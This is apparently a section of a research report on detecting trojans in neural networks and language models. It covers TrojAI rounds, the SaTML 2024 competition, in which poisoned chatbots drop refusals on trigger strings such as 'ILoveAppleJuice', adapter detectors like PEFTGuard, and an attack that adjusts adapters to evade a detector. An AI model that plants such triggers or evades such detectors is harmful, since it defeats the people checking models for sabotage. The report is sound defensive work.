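Huster and colleagues later applied their linear weight classifier, which adds up selected weights, to the challenge's training networks. They had no labels for the test networks, so they repeatedly held out 10 percent of the 250 training networks for each task and averaged the AUC. The table compares the results with and without sorting the numbers in each tensor.

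| Task | Architecture | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide Residual Network | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide Residual Network | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

With 250 networks, the AUC of a useless detector varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the unsorted results for MNIST and GTSRB are consistent with guessing. If Huster and colleagues had let the held-out networks influence the choice of weights, even meaningless weights would have scored well on every task, so these chance-level results make it unlikely that this error inflated the other scores.

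The sorted detector relies on the distribution of values in each tensor, which was enough to separate the groups completely on CIFAR-10. Exness did well with layer statistics, which summarize the same distributions. The similarity losses therefore had not matched the weight distributions closely enough to stop a linear classifier. We would also expect an additional stage of training to change these distributions, so we can't tell from the sorted scores whether the classifier was detecting trojans or fine-tuning.

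In all of these results, the held-out networks came from the same training procedure as the networks the classifier learned from, so they shared any accidents in that procedure. A somewhat better test was possible by the time Huster and colleagues published. They write that only the training networks had labels, but the Trojan Detection Challenge website had linked to the validation labels in the February after the competition. Those 1,000 networks would still share most features of the organizers' procedure, but the organizers had at least generated the replacements separately.

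### The odd score on CIFAR-100

An unsorted AUC of 1.0 would be surprising if every CIFAR-100 network had its own random starting weights, because the neurons would not line up across networks and the detector should perform poorly, as it did on MNIST.

Huster and colleagues say that all of the challenge's networks were "initialized from random weights". Reese and colleagues repeat this in the TrojAI final report, but they are describing the same method and experiments, so this is not independent confirmation. The organizers, who made the networks, say that they fine-tuned the trojaned ones "from the starting parameters of clean networks", which most naturally means from finished clean networks. The two accounts are compatible if the clean networks started from random weights and the trojaned ones started from the weights of clean networks. But Huster and colleagues leave out the fine-tuning,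 and they are also wrong or imprecise about the CIFAR architecture, which they give as ResNet18.

Neither account says how many different clean networks the organizers started from, or whether those networks also appear in the competition as clean examples. The CIFAR-100 score has at least three possible explanations.

The CIFAR-100 networks may all have had the same random starting weights, perhaps because the organizers reused a seed. If so, their neurons would correspond across networks, and the classifier could have learned either a real sign of the trojans or an effect of fine-tuning.

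Alternatively, the organizers may have made many of the trojaned networks from one or a few clean networks. Suppose a certain weight in one of these parent networks is 2 standard deviations above its average across unrelated clean networks. It would stay near that value in every trojaned copy, so that weight alone would distinguish the copies from unrelated clean networks with an AUC of about 0.98. A sum of many such weights would separate the two groups perfectly. This would be a pure shortcut, since the classifier would only be detecting the parent network, and its AUC would fall sharply on trojaned networks with other parents.

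The third explanation doesn't require the networks to share a starting point. As in the reinforcement-learning rounds, the trojaned networks may have differed from the clean ones across whole tensors, in which case the order of the neurons wouldn't matter. The classifier's preprocessing can make such a difference easier to detect, because it divides each tensor by its standard deviation without first subtracting the mean. A batch-normalization layer has a scale value for each channel, normally initialized to 1. If these values still average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.10, division turns them into numbers around 10. If fine-tuning raises the standard deviation to 0.11, the numbers fall to around 9.1. A change in spread therefore shifts the values at every position, whether or not they are sorted.

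This would also explain how the unsorted detector got 0.71 on CIFAR-10, well above chance. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so by the capacity argument its networks would have less room to hide a trojan, and the changes would be larger. The explanation is weaker for GTSRB, because the unsorted detector failed there even though Vision Transformers also have normalization layers with scale values that usually start at 1. Even if a change across whole tensors produced the CIFAR-100 score, either the trojan or the extra training could have caused it.

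No one has published the comparison that would separate these explanations, but it would be easy to make because the Trojan Detection Challenge's networks are public and their training labels have been available from the start. Someone could correlate the convolutional weights of every pair of CIFAR-100 networks, position by position. Unrelated networks should have correlations near zero. High correlations across all pairs would point to a common starting point, while high correlations only among the trojaned networks would point to a common parent. If each trojaned network instead matched one particular clean network, that would mean the organizers had released the parents too, and comparing each pair would show what fine-tuning had changed.

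## Competitions built by fine-tuning one base model

In some competitions, the organizers make every model by fine-tuning the same trained base model, with or without a trojan. Anyone who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of a suspect model to see exactly what fine-tuning changed. This makes trojans easier to find, but also any other difference in how the organizers fine-tuned the clean and trojaned models.

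### What subtraction leaves

Suppose one layer of the base model has two neurons with two weights each:

| Model | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80, −0.50 | 0.30, 0.10 | – |
| Clean, fine-tuned | 0.81, −0.50 | 0.29, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.00, −0.01, 0.01 |
| Trojaned, fine-tuned | 0.81, −0.50 | 0.29, 0.16 | 0.01, 0.00, −0.01, 0.06 |
| Clean, trained from scratch | 0.28, 0.12 | 0.79, −0.52 | −0.52, 0.62, 0.49, −0.62 |

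After subtraction, the trojan stands out in the last weight, which changed by 0.06 in the trojaned model and 0.01 in the clean one. The network trained from scratch does almost the same job as the base, but it learned the two neurons in the opposite order. Subtracting the base from this clean network therefore leaves differences about ten times as large as the trojan's. The example also understates the problem, because networks that start from different random weights don't usually learn neurons that match this closely.

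The advantage can be large even for a single weight. Suppose a trojan raises one weight by 0.01, and that weight otherwise varies across the fine-tuned networks with a standard deviation of 0.01. A detector that uses only this weight has an AUC of 0.76. Among networks trained from scratch, the weight might vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the AUC would then be 0.51.

A shared base also makes configuration cues easier to detect, because the same arithmetic applies if an extra epoch raises the weight by 0.01. How far fine-tuning moves a model from its base depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Organizers who start from one base therefore need to match these settings at least as carefully as organizers who train from scratch.

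### Why TrojAI preferred training from scratch

Reese and colleagues write that using a single source model made trojan detection "significantly easier", because entrants could look for odd behavior in how each model differed from the source. The TrojAI organizers therefore trained models from scratch whenever they could, which made the models' weights more varied. Trigger inversion, unlike weight analysis, worked better on the models trained from scratch, though the report gives no clear reason.

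For some tasks, the organizers had no practical alternative to fine-tuning. The object-detection rounds were among the first to use public pretrained models. All the large-language-model rounds used them too, because training even a small language model from scratch would have taken too much computing power.

Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as the more challenging and realistic option. It was probably more challenging, but its realism is doubtful. They say the program had in mind an attack in which someone downloads a popular model from a site such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. Fine-tuning every network from one base model reproduces that situation better than training each network from its own random start.

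The organizers may also have fine-tuned more often than this account suggests. According to Huster and colleagues, all models of the same architecture came from a shared reference model in most TrojAI rounds, including the September 2022 image-classification round. Their sorting results for that round, described earlier, are consistent with this claim for two of the three architectures.

It is hard to estimate from the scores how much easier a shared base model made detection. Skipping the subtraction lowered the linear classifier's AUC by at most 0.07 in the six rounds where its developers tried this. The classifier also did far better in the reinforcement-learning rounds, where the models had random starting weights, than in the object-detection round of February 2023, so the task and the variety of triggers must matter at least as much as a shared base.

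### The 2024 jailbreak-backdoor competition

In a competition held with the IEEE SaTML conference in 2024, the leading entrants compared the competition's models with one another instead of with the base model. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) made the five chatbots from one language model, LLaMA-2 7B. They trained each chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25 percent of the training data so that adding a secret string to the end of any request would switch off the refusals. Each chatbot had its own string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice".

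For each of the five models, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) that made the model's answers as harmful as possible. They had nothing to classify, because all five models contained a trojan. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The organizers received 12 valid submissions. The table gives the scores for the top three, the planted triggers, and no trigger.

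| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The top two entrants, TML and Krystof Mitka, both looked at the models' embeddings. A token's embedding is the list of numbers (4,096 in this case) that a language model looks up whenever the token appears. Training changes an embedding mainly when its token occurs in the training data. Tokens from the trigger occurred in a quarter of the training examples for one chatbot and much less often in those for the other four, so their embeddings should differ between that chatbot and the rest.

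To see why comparing several models helps, suppose each embedding is a single number, and fine-tuning changed four of them as follows:

| Token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| "harm" | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| "Juice" (in A's trigger) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "Spy" (in B's trigger) | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Someone who compared model A only with the base would suspect "the" first, then "harm". Safety training changed these two tokens by about the same amount in A and B, so comparing A with B removes them and leaves "Juice" and "Spy" as the tokens that differ strongly. Comparing A with C leaves only "Juice", which belongs to A's trigger.

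TML compared the token embeddings of all five models in pairs. For each pair, it listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were farthest apart, and for each model it kept only the tokens that appeared in all four of that model's lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, out of a vocabulary of 32,001. There are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens from the full vocabulary, but only about 300 million from a list of 50. TML then searched by changing one token at a time and keeping every change that made the model's answers more harmful.

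Mitka averaged each token's distance from the other four models and took the tokens with the highest averages. For model 5 these were only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacks only the final exclamation mark of the real trigger. For model 4, Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

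Comparing embeddings helped most on model 5, where no other entrant scored below −1.3. Cod, which used a genetic algorithm and did not compare embeddings, trailed Mitka by 9.2 points in total, 7.6 of them on model 5. Their scores on the other four models were close.

A string that defeats a model's refusals is not necessarily the planted trigger. Models 1 and 4 often repeated a refusal message, which TML could use to guide a different search. The string it found for model 4 shared no token with "ILoveAppleJuice" and produced more harmful answers. Mitka's near-exact matches are much better evidence of finding the trojan itself, because nobody would find them by searching for any string that defeats the refusals.

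### What a defender with one model could compare

A company that has downloaded one suspect chatbot has no sibling models, trained on the same data with different triggers, to compare it with. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that don't need an equivalent model without the trigger. The winning method in their competition compared such models, so it depended on how they had built the competition, even though the strings it produced were real and anyone could test them.

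The defender could still download LLaMA-2 and subtract its weights, but this would have the same problem as comparing model A with the base in the example above, where two ordinary tokens ranked above the trigger. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also move the embeddings of rare tokens. A chatbot for fruit growers would have an unusual embedding for "Apple" without being trojaned.

A defender with the safety-training data could fine-tune a clean model from the same base and subtract its weights from the suspect model's, which would remove most of the changes caused by ordinary safety training. The competition's organizers released such data, but a company that downloads a model rarely gets it. The attacker could also poison less of the data, which would probably change the embeddings of the trigger's tokens less. Rando and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 5% of the data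 was enough for this attack.

### Classifiers trained on adapters

The adapters mentioned earlier with weight classifiers suit this kind of comparison. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. The number of columns in *B* is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, the two matrices for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The adapter file contains only *B* and *A*, so anyone who downloads it already has the difference from the base model.

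In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained and published 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Their detector of the same name computes *BA* for each layer, stacks the results and passes them to a neural network trained on labeled adapters. It correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of new adapters across five training datasets, and did equally well on adapters for seven base models, with a separate classifier for each.

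In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues compared 250 clean adapters with 250 backdoored ones that shared a base model, dataset, adapter method and rank. They poisoned 5 percent of the training data. The groups also had similar average accuracy on ordinary inputs:

| Task | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentiment | 97.0% | 96.0–97.3% |
| News topics | 94.0% | 93.8–94.3% |
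| Question answering | 64.7% | 66.1% |

*Ranges cover the different attacks on the same task.*

This makes accuracy an unlikely explanation for the near-perfect detection, although the spreads could differ even though the averages are similar. The paper doesn't report the adapters' learning rates or training lengths, so a configuration cue remains possible.

In a set of adapters made with a method called AdaLoRA, the trojans had an average attack success rate of only 11 percent, but a classifier trained on that set still labeled every test adapter correctly. Because the trojans usually failed, the classifier was probably detecting the effects of the poisoned data, or of some other difference in training, rather than working trojans. Sun and colleagues want such adapters caught anyway, because a model that only occasionally produces toxic text is still a risk.

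### Unseen attacks and other settings

Sun and colleagues also trained the detector on one attack and tested it on others, using the news-topic adapters. The attacks used four triggers: a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The table gives the AUC.

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed sentence** | 0.996 | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.965 |
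| **Rare word** | 0.670 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.662 |
| **Structure** | 0.845 | 0.828 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| **Style** | 0.718 | 0.795 | 0.849 | 1.000 |

On unseen attacks the average AUC was 0.82, but accuracy was often much lower. In six of the twelve transfers it was exactly 50 percent, as if the detector had given every adapter the same label.

The lower scores are some evidence against a shortcut shared by all four attacks. The clean adapters were the same for each attack. If every backdoored adapter had differed from them in some setting such as training length, a classifier trained on one attack would probably have kept its near-perfect score on the others. The classifier evidently learned something more specific to the attack it was trained on.

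Training on three attacks at once worked better. With some changes to the training method, including averaging the weights of three classifiers, the AUC on the fourth attack was 0.92 to 0.99 and the accuracy was 90 to 95 percent. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared versions of the method on one of the supposedly unseen attacks. All four attacks also taught the adapter to answer "World", so some of the transfer may reflect a general bias toward that answer. An attack with another target topic would have been a harder test.

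A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters transferred almost perfectly to three related methods and to ranks from 8 to 2,048, but on AdaLoRA adapters it had an AUC of 0.000. Sun and colleagues describe this as weak transfer and suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank alters the pattern a backdoor leaves. Taken at face value, an AUC of zero means that the detector ranked every backdoored adapter below every clean one, so the property it used still separated the two groups completely, but in the opposite direction. That property may have been the size of the weight changes or some other by-product of training, since a sign of a working trojan shouldn't reverse in this way.

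The researchers also tested whether an attacker could evade their detector by training a copy of it and adjusting a backdoored adapter's weights until the copy classified it as clean. With large enough adjustments, every adapter escaped detection. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 97 percent, but the average attack success rate fell from nearly 100 to 46 percent, with wide variation between adapters. The researchers see this drop as a considerable drawback for the attacker, though a trojan that works about half the time may be good enough for many attackers. The drop also suggests that the detector's evidence has some connection to the trojan, since removing that evidence made the trojan less effective.

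The adapter study discussed earlier, which used the same two types of attack in training and testing, matched its clean and poisoned adapters less carefully. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed 20 statistics from a single layer and reached 100 percent accuracy on three base models. They trained the clean adapters in the calibration set on eight datasets, ranging from grade-school mathematics to computer code. For the poisoned adapters, they list the types of attack and the poisoning rates but no datasets. If the poisoned adapters came from only one or two tasks, differences between tasks could have helped the detector separate them from the clean ones. A simple difference in training length or learning rate is unlikely to explain the result, however, because the overall size of the weight changes was one of the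 least informative statistics, with an average AUC of about 0.6.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, matched the training settings more closely, giving clean and backdoored adapters the same rank, learning rate and limit of 200 training steps. The adapters taught a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to recognize malicious prompts, but the backdoored ones let through any prompt that began with a reference to a certain technical standard. Lelle measured how much each part of the model had changed and used the unevenness of these changes as a score, which perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones across all 34.

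On the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, the AUC of this score fell to 0.65. The random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did, so ordinary variation between training runs hid the trojan. The figure is rough because it comes from only four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, some of which were trained on as few as three poisoned examples. Even so, the perfect detection on one base model did not carry over to the other.

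The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, although the score still separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly within each rank. A defender could correct for this, since the files that come with an adapter include its rank.

To find which parts of the small model the trojan used, Lelle also overwrote the signals inside chosen layers and checked whether the trigger still worked. The trojan depended mainly on the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers, and the weight changes associated with poisoning were also concentrated in feed-forward blocks. The match is only approximate, because the matrices with the largest changes were not the ones with the strongest effect on the trojan. But few other studies of weight-based detection have checked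 whether the weight changes match the parts the trojan uses.

### When the base model is available

Subtracting the base is still legitimate when the detector's users would have the base model too. An adapter is useless without its base model, so anyone who downloads one knows what the base is. Lelle also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the base, because users can check the file against its published hash. A fine-tuned copy of a popular model is also easy to compare with the original.

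Comparing a model with its base is especially informative when an attacker edits the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that inserts a trojan into a language model by changing a few chosen matrices, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Subtracting the base model's weights would leave exact zeros everywhere except in those matrices. That would prove somebody had edited the model, but not that they had added a trojan, because BadEdit builds on a technique for changing the facts a model has learned, which someone might use to correct a mistake.

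It is less realistic to assume that the defender has hundreds of labeled models fine-tuned from that base. A defender can make them, and PEFTGuard reached 97 percent accuracy with only 100 training adapters. But the defender has to guess how the attacker worked, so the scores on unseen attacks indicate practical performance better than the near-perfect scores do.

If the defender doesn't know which base a model came from, they can try subtracting the weights of public models of the same size from the model's weights. The right base would leave small differences, while a wrong one would leave large differences everywhere, as with the network trained from scratch in the first example. This doesn't help if the base is private.

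Further training can also obscure the weight changes a trojan causes. In the earlier calculation, a single weight gave an AUC of 0.76 when ordinary fine-tuning varied it with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a long period of harmless training then raised the standard deviation to 0.05, the AUC would fall to 0.56, even if the trojan still worked. If the base model itself contains the trojan, subtracting the base model's weights removes all the evidence.

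## How TrojAI changed its rounds to remove cues

TrojAI's organizers changed their rounds many times. Most of the changes either kept entrants from fitting detectors to particular test models or made the trojans harder to find. Few removed a difference between the clean and trojaned models, and the published scores are rarely enough to compare detectors before and after a change.

### Sequestered testing and the holdout set

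NIST ran each entrant's detector itself, on a virtual machine with no network connection, rather than sending out the test models and asking for predictions as the NeurIPS organizers did. According to Reese and colleagues, the goal was automatic detection, and entrants who had the models might have solved some by hand, for instance by studying their inputs and outputs.

Teams got back a score and the logs of the run. A score contains some information about the labels, and teams could submit about every 12 hours, so a team could make a small change to its detector, keep the change if the score rose, and try another. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". NIST checked for this by running the detectors on the holdout set, whose models the teams had not been tuning against. In the first round, two of five detectors failed this check. NIST also ran submissions on the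 released training models to see how much worse they did on the test set.

None of these checks can reveal a shortcut cue present in every set, because a detector that relies on the cue would not score lower on new models. To the organizers, the epoch-counting detector in the earlier example would appear to generalize well.

Official submissions also had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new population of similar models, so that the software would still be useful after the round. This requirement could have helped more, because it would let NIST retrain a detector on models made in a different way.

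### Fewer training models

The organizers also released fewer labeled models over time, though the decline was not steady. The table gives the counts that Reese and colleagues list for some rounds.

| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
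| December 2022 | PDF malware | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| March 2024 | Network traffic | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | – |
| October 2024 | Language models | 11 | 136 | – |

The stated aim of the smaller training set was to encourage more general detectors and to imitate a defender who has few examples. A smaller set does make a cue harder to learn, but Reese and colleagues don't present the change as a way to remove cues, and they don't compare scores from before and after when they explain it.

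In the earlier epoch example, a gap of one epoch between the groups gave an AUC of 0.56. With 1,000 training models, half of them trojaned, the AUC of an uninformative feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.56 is about three standard deviations above chance. With only 12 models, the standard deviation is about 0.17, and an AUC of 0.56 can't be distinguished from chance.

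Even a perfect cue is hard to identify from 12 models if the detector uses many features. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 are trojaned, so an irrelevant feature has a 2 in 924 chance of perfectly separating the trojaned models from the clean ones, in one direction or the other. Among 10,000 independent irrelevant features, about 22 would do so, and a weight classifier could not distinguish the real cue from them.

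The same arithmetic applies to real signs of a trojan, so a small training set gives them no advantage over shortcut cues. It does favor methods that learn less from labeled models, such as trigger inversion, which needs them mainly to set a cut-off. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially in the later phases. The shortage of training models may have contributed to its success, but the models were also getting larger, which by itself makes weight analysis harder.

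The figure of 12 training models for April 2024 is doubtful. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the official description of the round, entrants received only two models, both trojaned, and had to look on Hugging Face for clean ones. NIST's catalog record for the training set doesn't show any models being added later, so entrants probably got only two.

This arrangement made one kind of population cue misleading. If an entrant trained a classifier to separate NIST's two trojaned models from clean models that other people had published, the easiest difference to learn would be NIST's own fine-tuning data and settings. But NIST had fine-tuned the clean test models too, so the classifier would flag all 12 test models without distinguishing the six trojaned ones.

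### What a test set of twelve can show

The April 2024 models had about 7 billion parameters each. The 24 models that Reese and colleagues count take up 305 gigabytes, while all 1,200 models of the first round take up 123. A small test set was understandable given the size of the models, but it makes a high score much weaker evidence.

Six of the 12 test models were trojaned, so a detector that ranks them at random has a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect AUC and about a 1 in 21 chance of an AUC of at least 0.8. If a team submitted a random ranking every 12 hours for a month, 60 in all, it would have a 6 percent chance of at least one perfect score and a 94 percent chance of at least one score of 0.8 or more. Real submissions resemble one another, so repeated attempts raise the odds less than this. But a team that keeps the changes that helped will do better than one that guesses afresh each time.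 The leaderboard included a table of each team's best result, which luck inflates more than any other result.

Even a holdout set of only 12 models, the same size as the test set, would have exposed most detectors that scored well by chance. A random ranking that reached 0.8 on the test set would have about a 5 percent chance of reaching 0.8 again. But Reese and colleagues list no holdout set for this round or for the language-model round of October 2024.

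The October round had 136 test models, enough to make a high score by chance unlikely. If half of them were trojaned, the AUC of a random ranking would have a standard deviation of 0.05, so a random ranking would almost never score 0.8. The organizers put nearly all of that round's models into the test set and released only 11, which is a better use of a limited number of models if the aim is to measure how well detectors work.

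### How NIST divided settings between the two groups

To remove a configuration cue, the organizers must give clean and trojaned models the same mix of settings. Reducing the number of examples only makes the cue harder to find. NIST's documentation is less clear about the mix of settings than about the triggers.

NIST says that half of the first round's 1,000 models were trojaned, but doesn't say whether half of each architecture was. Even a modest imbalance would let a detector do better than chance by looking only at the architecture. If the three architectures were equally common, but 60 percent of the ResNet50 models, 50 percent of the DenseNet-121 models and 40 percent of the Inception-v3 models were trojaned, such a detector would have an AUC of 0.59. The models' metadata file lists the architectures, so anyone can count them.

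The fine-tuning method may also have been a cue in the April 2024 language models. NIST trojaned half of the models. It also fully fine-tuned half and used LoRA adapters for the other half, but it did not say whether it balanced the two methods across clean and trojaned models. The two released models, one of each type, show that not all the trojaned models used adapters. A detector can recognize an adapter model without any analysis because the model's folder includes a separate copy of the base model.

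With so few models, assigning adapters at random would probably have created a cue. If NIST had chosen six of the 12 test models at random to be adapters, there would have been a 57 percent chance of an uneven split between clean and trojaned models. The most likely uneven split puts four adapters in one group and two in the other. Ranking the models by type alone would then give an AUC of 0.67 or 0.33, and an entrant could learn from a single submission whether to reverse the ranking.

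NIST has published notices about two early sets of models, and neither notice concerns a cue. NIST's *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* warns that the models from the program's trial run were made to test the infrastructure and "should not be used for research". The other notice covers the software bug in the first round that left some models labeled "poisoned" without a trigger. NIST's message to entrants lists four such models, two for training and two for testing, whereas the round's official page lists four for training and two for testing. The page may list two models twice under different numbers, which would make the total four, not six.

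The four mislabeled models would be useful as controls. They went through the procedure for making trojaned models but came out without a trigger, so a detector that flagged them would have been reacting to something else. Four models are too few to support a conclusion, but an organizer could deliberately make a hundred.

### The two network-traffic rounds

In February 2024, TrojAI opened a round with models that classify network traffic as harmless or as coming from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled remotely. The harmless traffic came from applications such as Gmail and Skype. Each model takes as input the first 784 bytes of a session, arranged as a 28-by-28 grayscale image with one pixel per byte. The organizers then built a second round, for March, with the same task, architectures and poisoning methods. They changed only the data preparation, replacing the MAC and IP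 addresses in each packet with random ones.

These addresses identify the devices that sent and received the traffic. If the botnet recordings came from a few machines, a model could learn to recognize those machines and ignore what they were sending. It would then do well on the recordings but fail to detect botnets on other machines.

Reese and colleagues say the change was meant "to avoid overfitting on these header values", but they don't say what would overfit. They almost certainly mean the traffic models, because they are describing the data those models trained on, and a trojan detector looks for differences between models, not between packets. The addresses were a shortcut for telling botnets from Gmail but not a cue for trojans, because clean and trojaned models had trained on the same recordings and could rely on the addresses equally.

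The change may still have affected how easy the trojans were to detect. In these rounds, the organizers added the trigger to harmless traffic without changing its label. A model trained on this traffic learns to associate the trigger with harmless traffic, so an attacker can add the trigger to botnet traffic to have it classified as harmless. But a model that already recognizes harmless traffic by its addresses is unlikely to learn much from the trigger.

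The update rule for the final layer, given earlier, shows the size of this effect. If the addresses alone let the model give "harmless" a probability of 0.99, a triggered example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. If the model must rely on the content alone and gives "harmless" a probability of 0.80, that factor is 0.20, which is 20 times as large. Random addresses could therefore have produced stronger trojans, with larger changes to the weights, although nobody seems to have tested this.

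It isn't possible to tell from the available scores whether detection changed. ICSI's weight-statistics pipeline had an AUC of 0.72 in round 18, and the order of the rounds in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* confirms that this was the February round. ICSI's published results don't include later rounds. A March score would also be hard to interpret, because the organizers increased the number of training models from 48 to 384 at the same time. To isolate the effect of the addresses, someone could train the same detector on 48 models from each round.

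### Testing a round against existing detectors

The organizers took a more direct approach in the November 2023 round, which had models that classify Android apps as harmless or malicious. They wanted a difficult round, so they first tested existing detection methods on their trojaned models. The best method, a classifier based on the models' gradients, had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against an attack called Combined Greedy.

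A trial like this can reveal a cue before any entrant finds it, but only if one of the detectors in the trial can use that cue. The ICSI pipeline later scored 0.99 on the same round from the weights alone. It may have detected real marks of the trojans or a difference in how the organizers trained the two groups. Either way, the trial had not led the organizers to remove it. Simple layer statistics take minutes to compute, so it would make sense to include them in every such trial.

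### Memorized trigger phrases

The April 2024 language models had the clearest giveaway that the organizers found and tried to fix. NIST trained these models to give a fixed response to a certain word or phrase, called a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that the models often completed a trigger when given only its first word. When the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, the model always followed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which would be odd for an ordinary language model.

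A language model learns by predicting each token of its training text from the tokens before it. The organizers had put the trigger into the text many times, so the model learned to predict the trigger as well as the response.

The habit makes the trigger far easier to find. If each of its three words is a single token and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. But someone who gives the model each token on its own, and looks for a continuation with unusually high probability, needs only 32,000 tries to find the start of the phrase. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detection method that relies on a similar observation, that trojan sequences produce distinct patterns in a model's output probabilities.

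Whether this was a shortcut or just a weak trojan depends on what we want the score to measure. By the definition used so far, reciting the trigger is a shortcut cue, because the trojan has to respond when a user types the phrase but would work just as well if the model could not produce it. It is also an insertion trace, since it results from training the model to predict the trigger text.

This trace leads to the trigger, unlike a difference in training length. Someone who recovers "mercury laboratory thermometer" can type it in and see whether the model gives the attacker's response. A detector that does this has found the trojan, and its score is good evidence of that, at least for attackers who train their models in the same way. I would therefore call the trace a sign of a badly hidden trojan if the detector tests the phrase, and a shortcut if the detector only notices that the model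 has memorized something.

A detector of the second kind would wrongly flag many clean models. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents may repeat a slogan or legal notice thousands of times, and the chatbot will recite it from its first word. The organizers could have tested for this by training their clean models on harmless phrases repeated as often as the triggers. NIST has withheld the fine-tuning data, so it is unclear whether the clean models had memorized anything comparable.

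The organizers responded by changing what the trigger does. They used a Llama model to write altered answers to a set of questions, then trained language models on both the original and the altered answers. In one example, when the trigger is present, the model answers the question correctly and then shifts into an advertisement for a made-up product. The trojaned model wrote advertisements that were not in its training data, often related to the user's question. Reese and colleagues consider this a marked improvement, based on the variety of the advertisements rather than a drop in detection scores.

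The new method removes the fixed response, so a search for one memorized answer should no longer work. But the model may still memorize the trigger, which was still an exact word or phrase. Reese and colleagues don't say whether the model was trained to predict only the answers or the users' questions as well. If it was trained on both, it would again be trained many times to predict the trigger, and might still complete it from the first word.

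### Trojans in a model's structure

The organizers excluded trojans hidden in a network's architecture instead of its weights, such as an added component that reacts to the trigger. Reese and colleagues left these out because a buyer can find them by inspection. Most models use a well-known published design, so the buyer can compare the model with that design and ask the seller to explain any difference.

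The exclusion also prevented an obvious cue. If some trojaned models had contained an extra component and no clean ones had, a detector could have identified those models by listing their parts, without knowing what the component did. It would have flagged a harmless modification just as easily.

The argument for inspection is weaker without a standard design to compare against. The PDF-malware models of December 2022, for instance, varied in depth and activation function. A buyer could still read the network's definition, but an unfamiliar part would stand out less than in a ResNet50. The competition's scores do not measure how well detectors would handle this case, because every trojan they had to find was in the weights.

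## Testing whether a detector has learned trojans or its training population

Organizers usually make test models the same way as training models. The second TrojAI image round, according to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, had 144 test models from "an identical generating distribution". A detector that relies on a side effect of that process will do as well on such a test set as one that finds trojans. Telling the two apart requires testing the detector on models from elsewhere or on models made for the purpose. The TrojAI organizers tried the first approach, using models they already had.

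### Running detectors on other rounds' models

Reese and colleagues call a detector over-specialized if it works on the round it was built for but not on others. To measure this, the TrojAI test team ran each detector submitted to round 2, 3 or 4 on the models from all three rounds. They couldn't include rounds with other tasks, because a detector written for image classifiers won't run on a text model.

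They published the results as color charts of cross-entropy. The table summarizes their written descriptions of the teams that did well in at least one round.

| Team | Built for | On Round 2 | On Round 3 | On Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | good | weak | poor |
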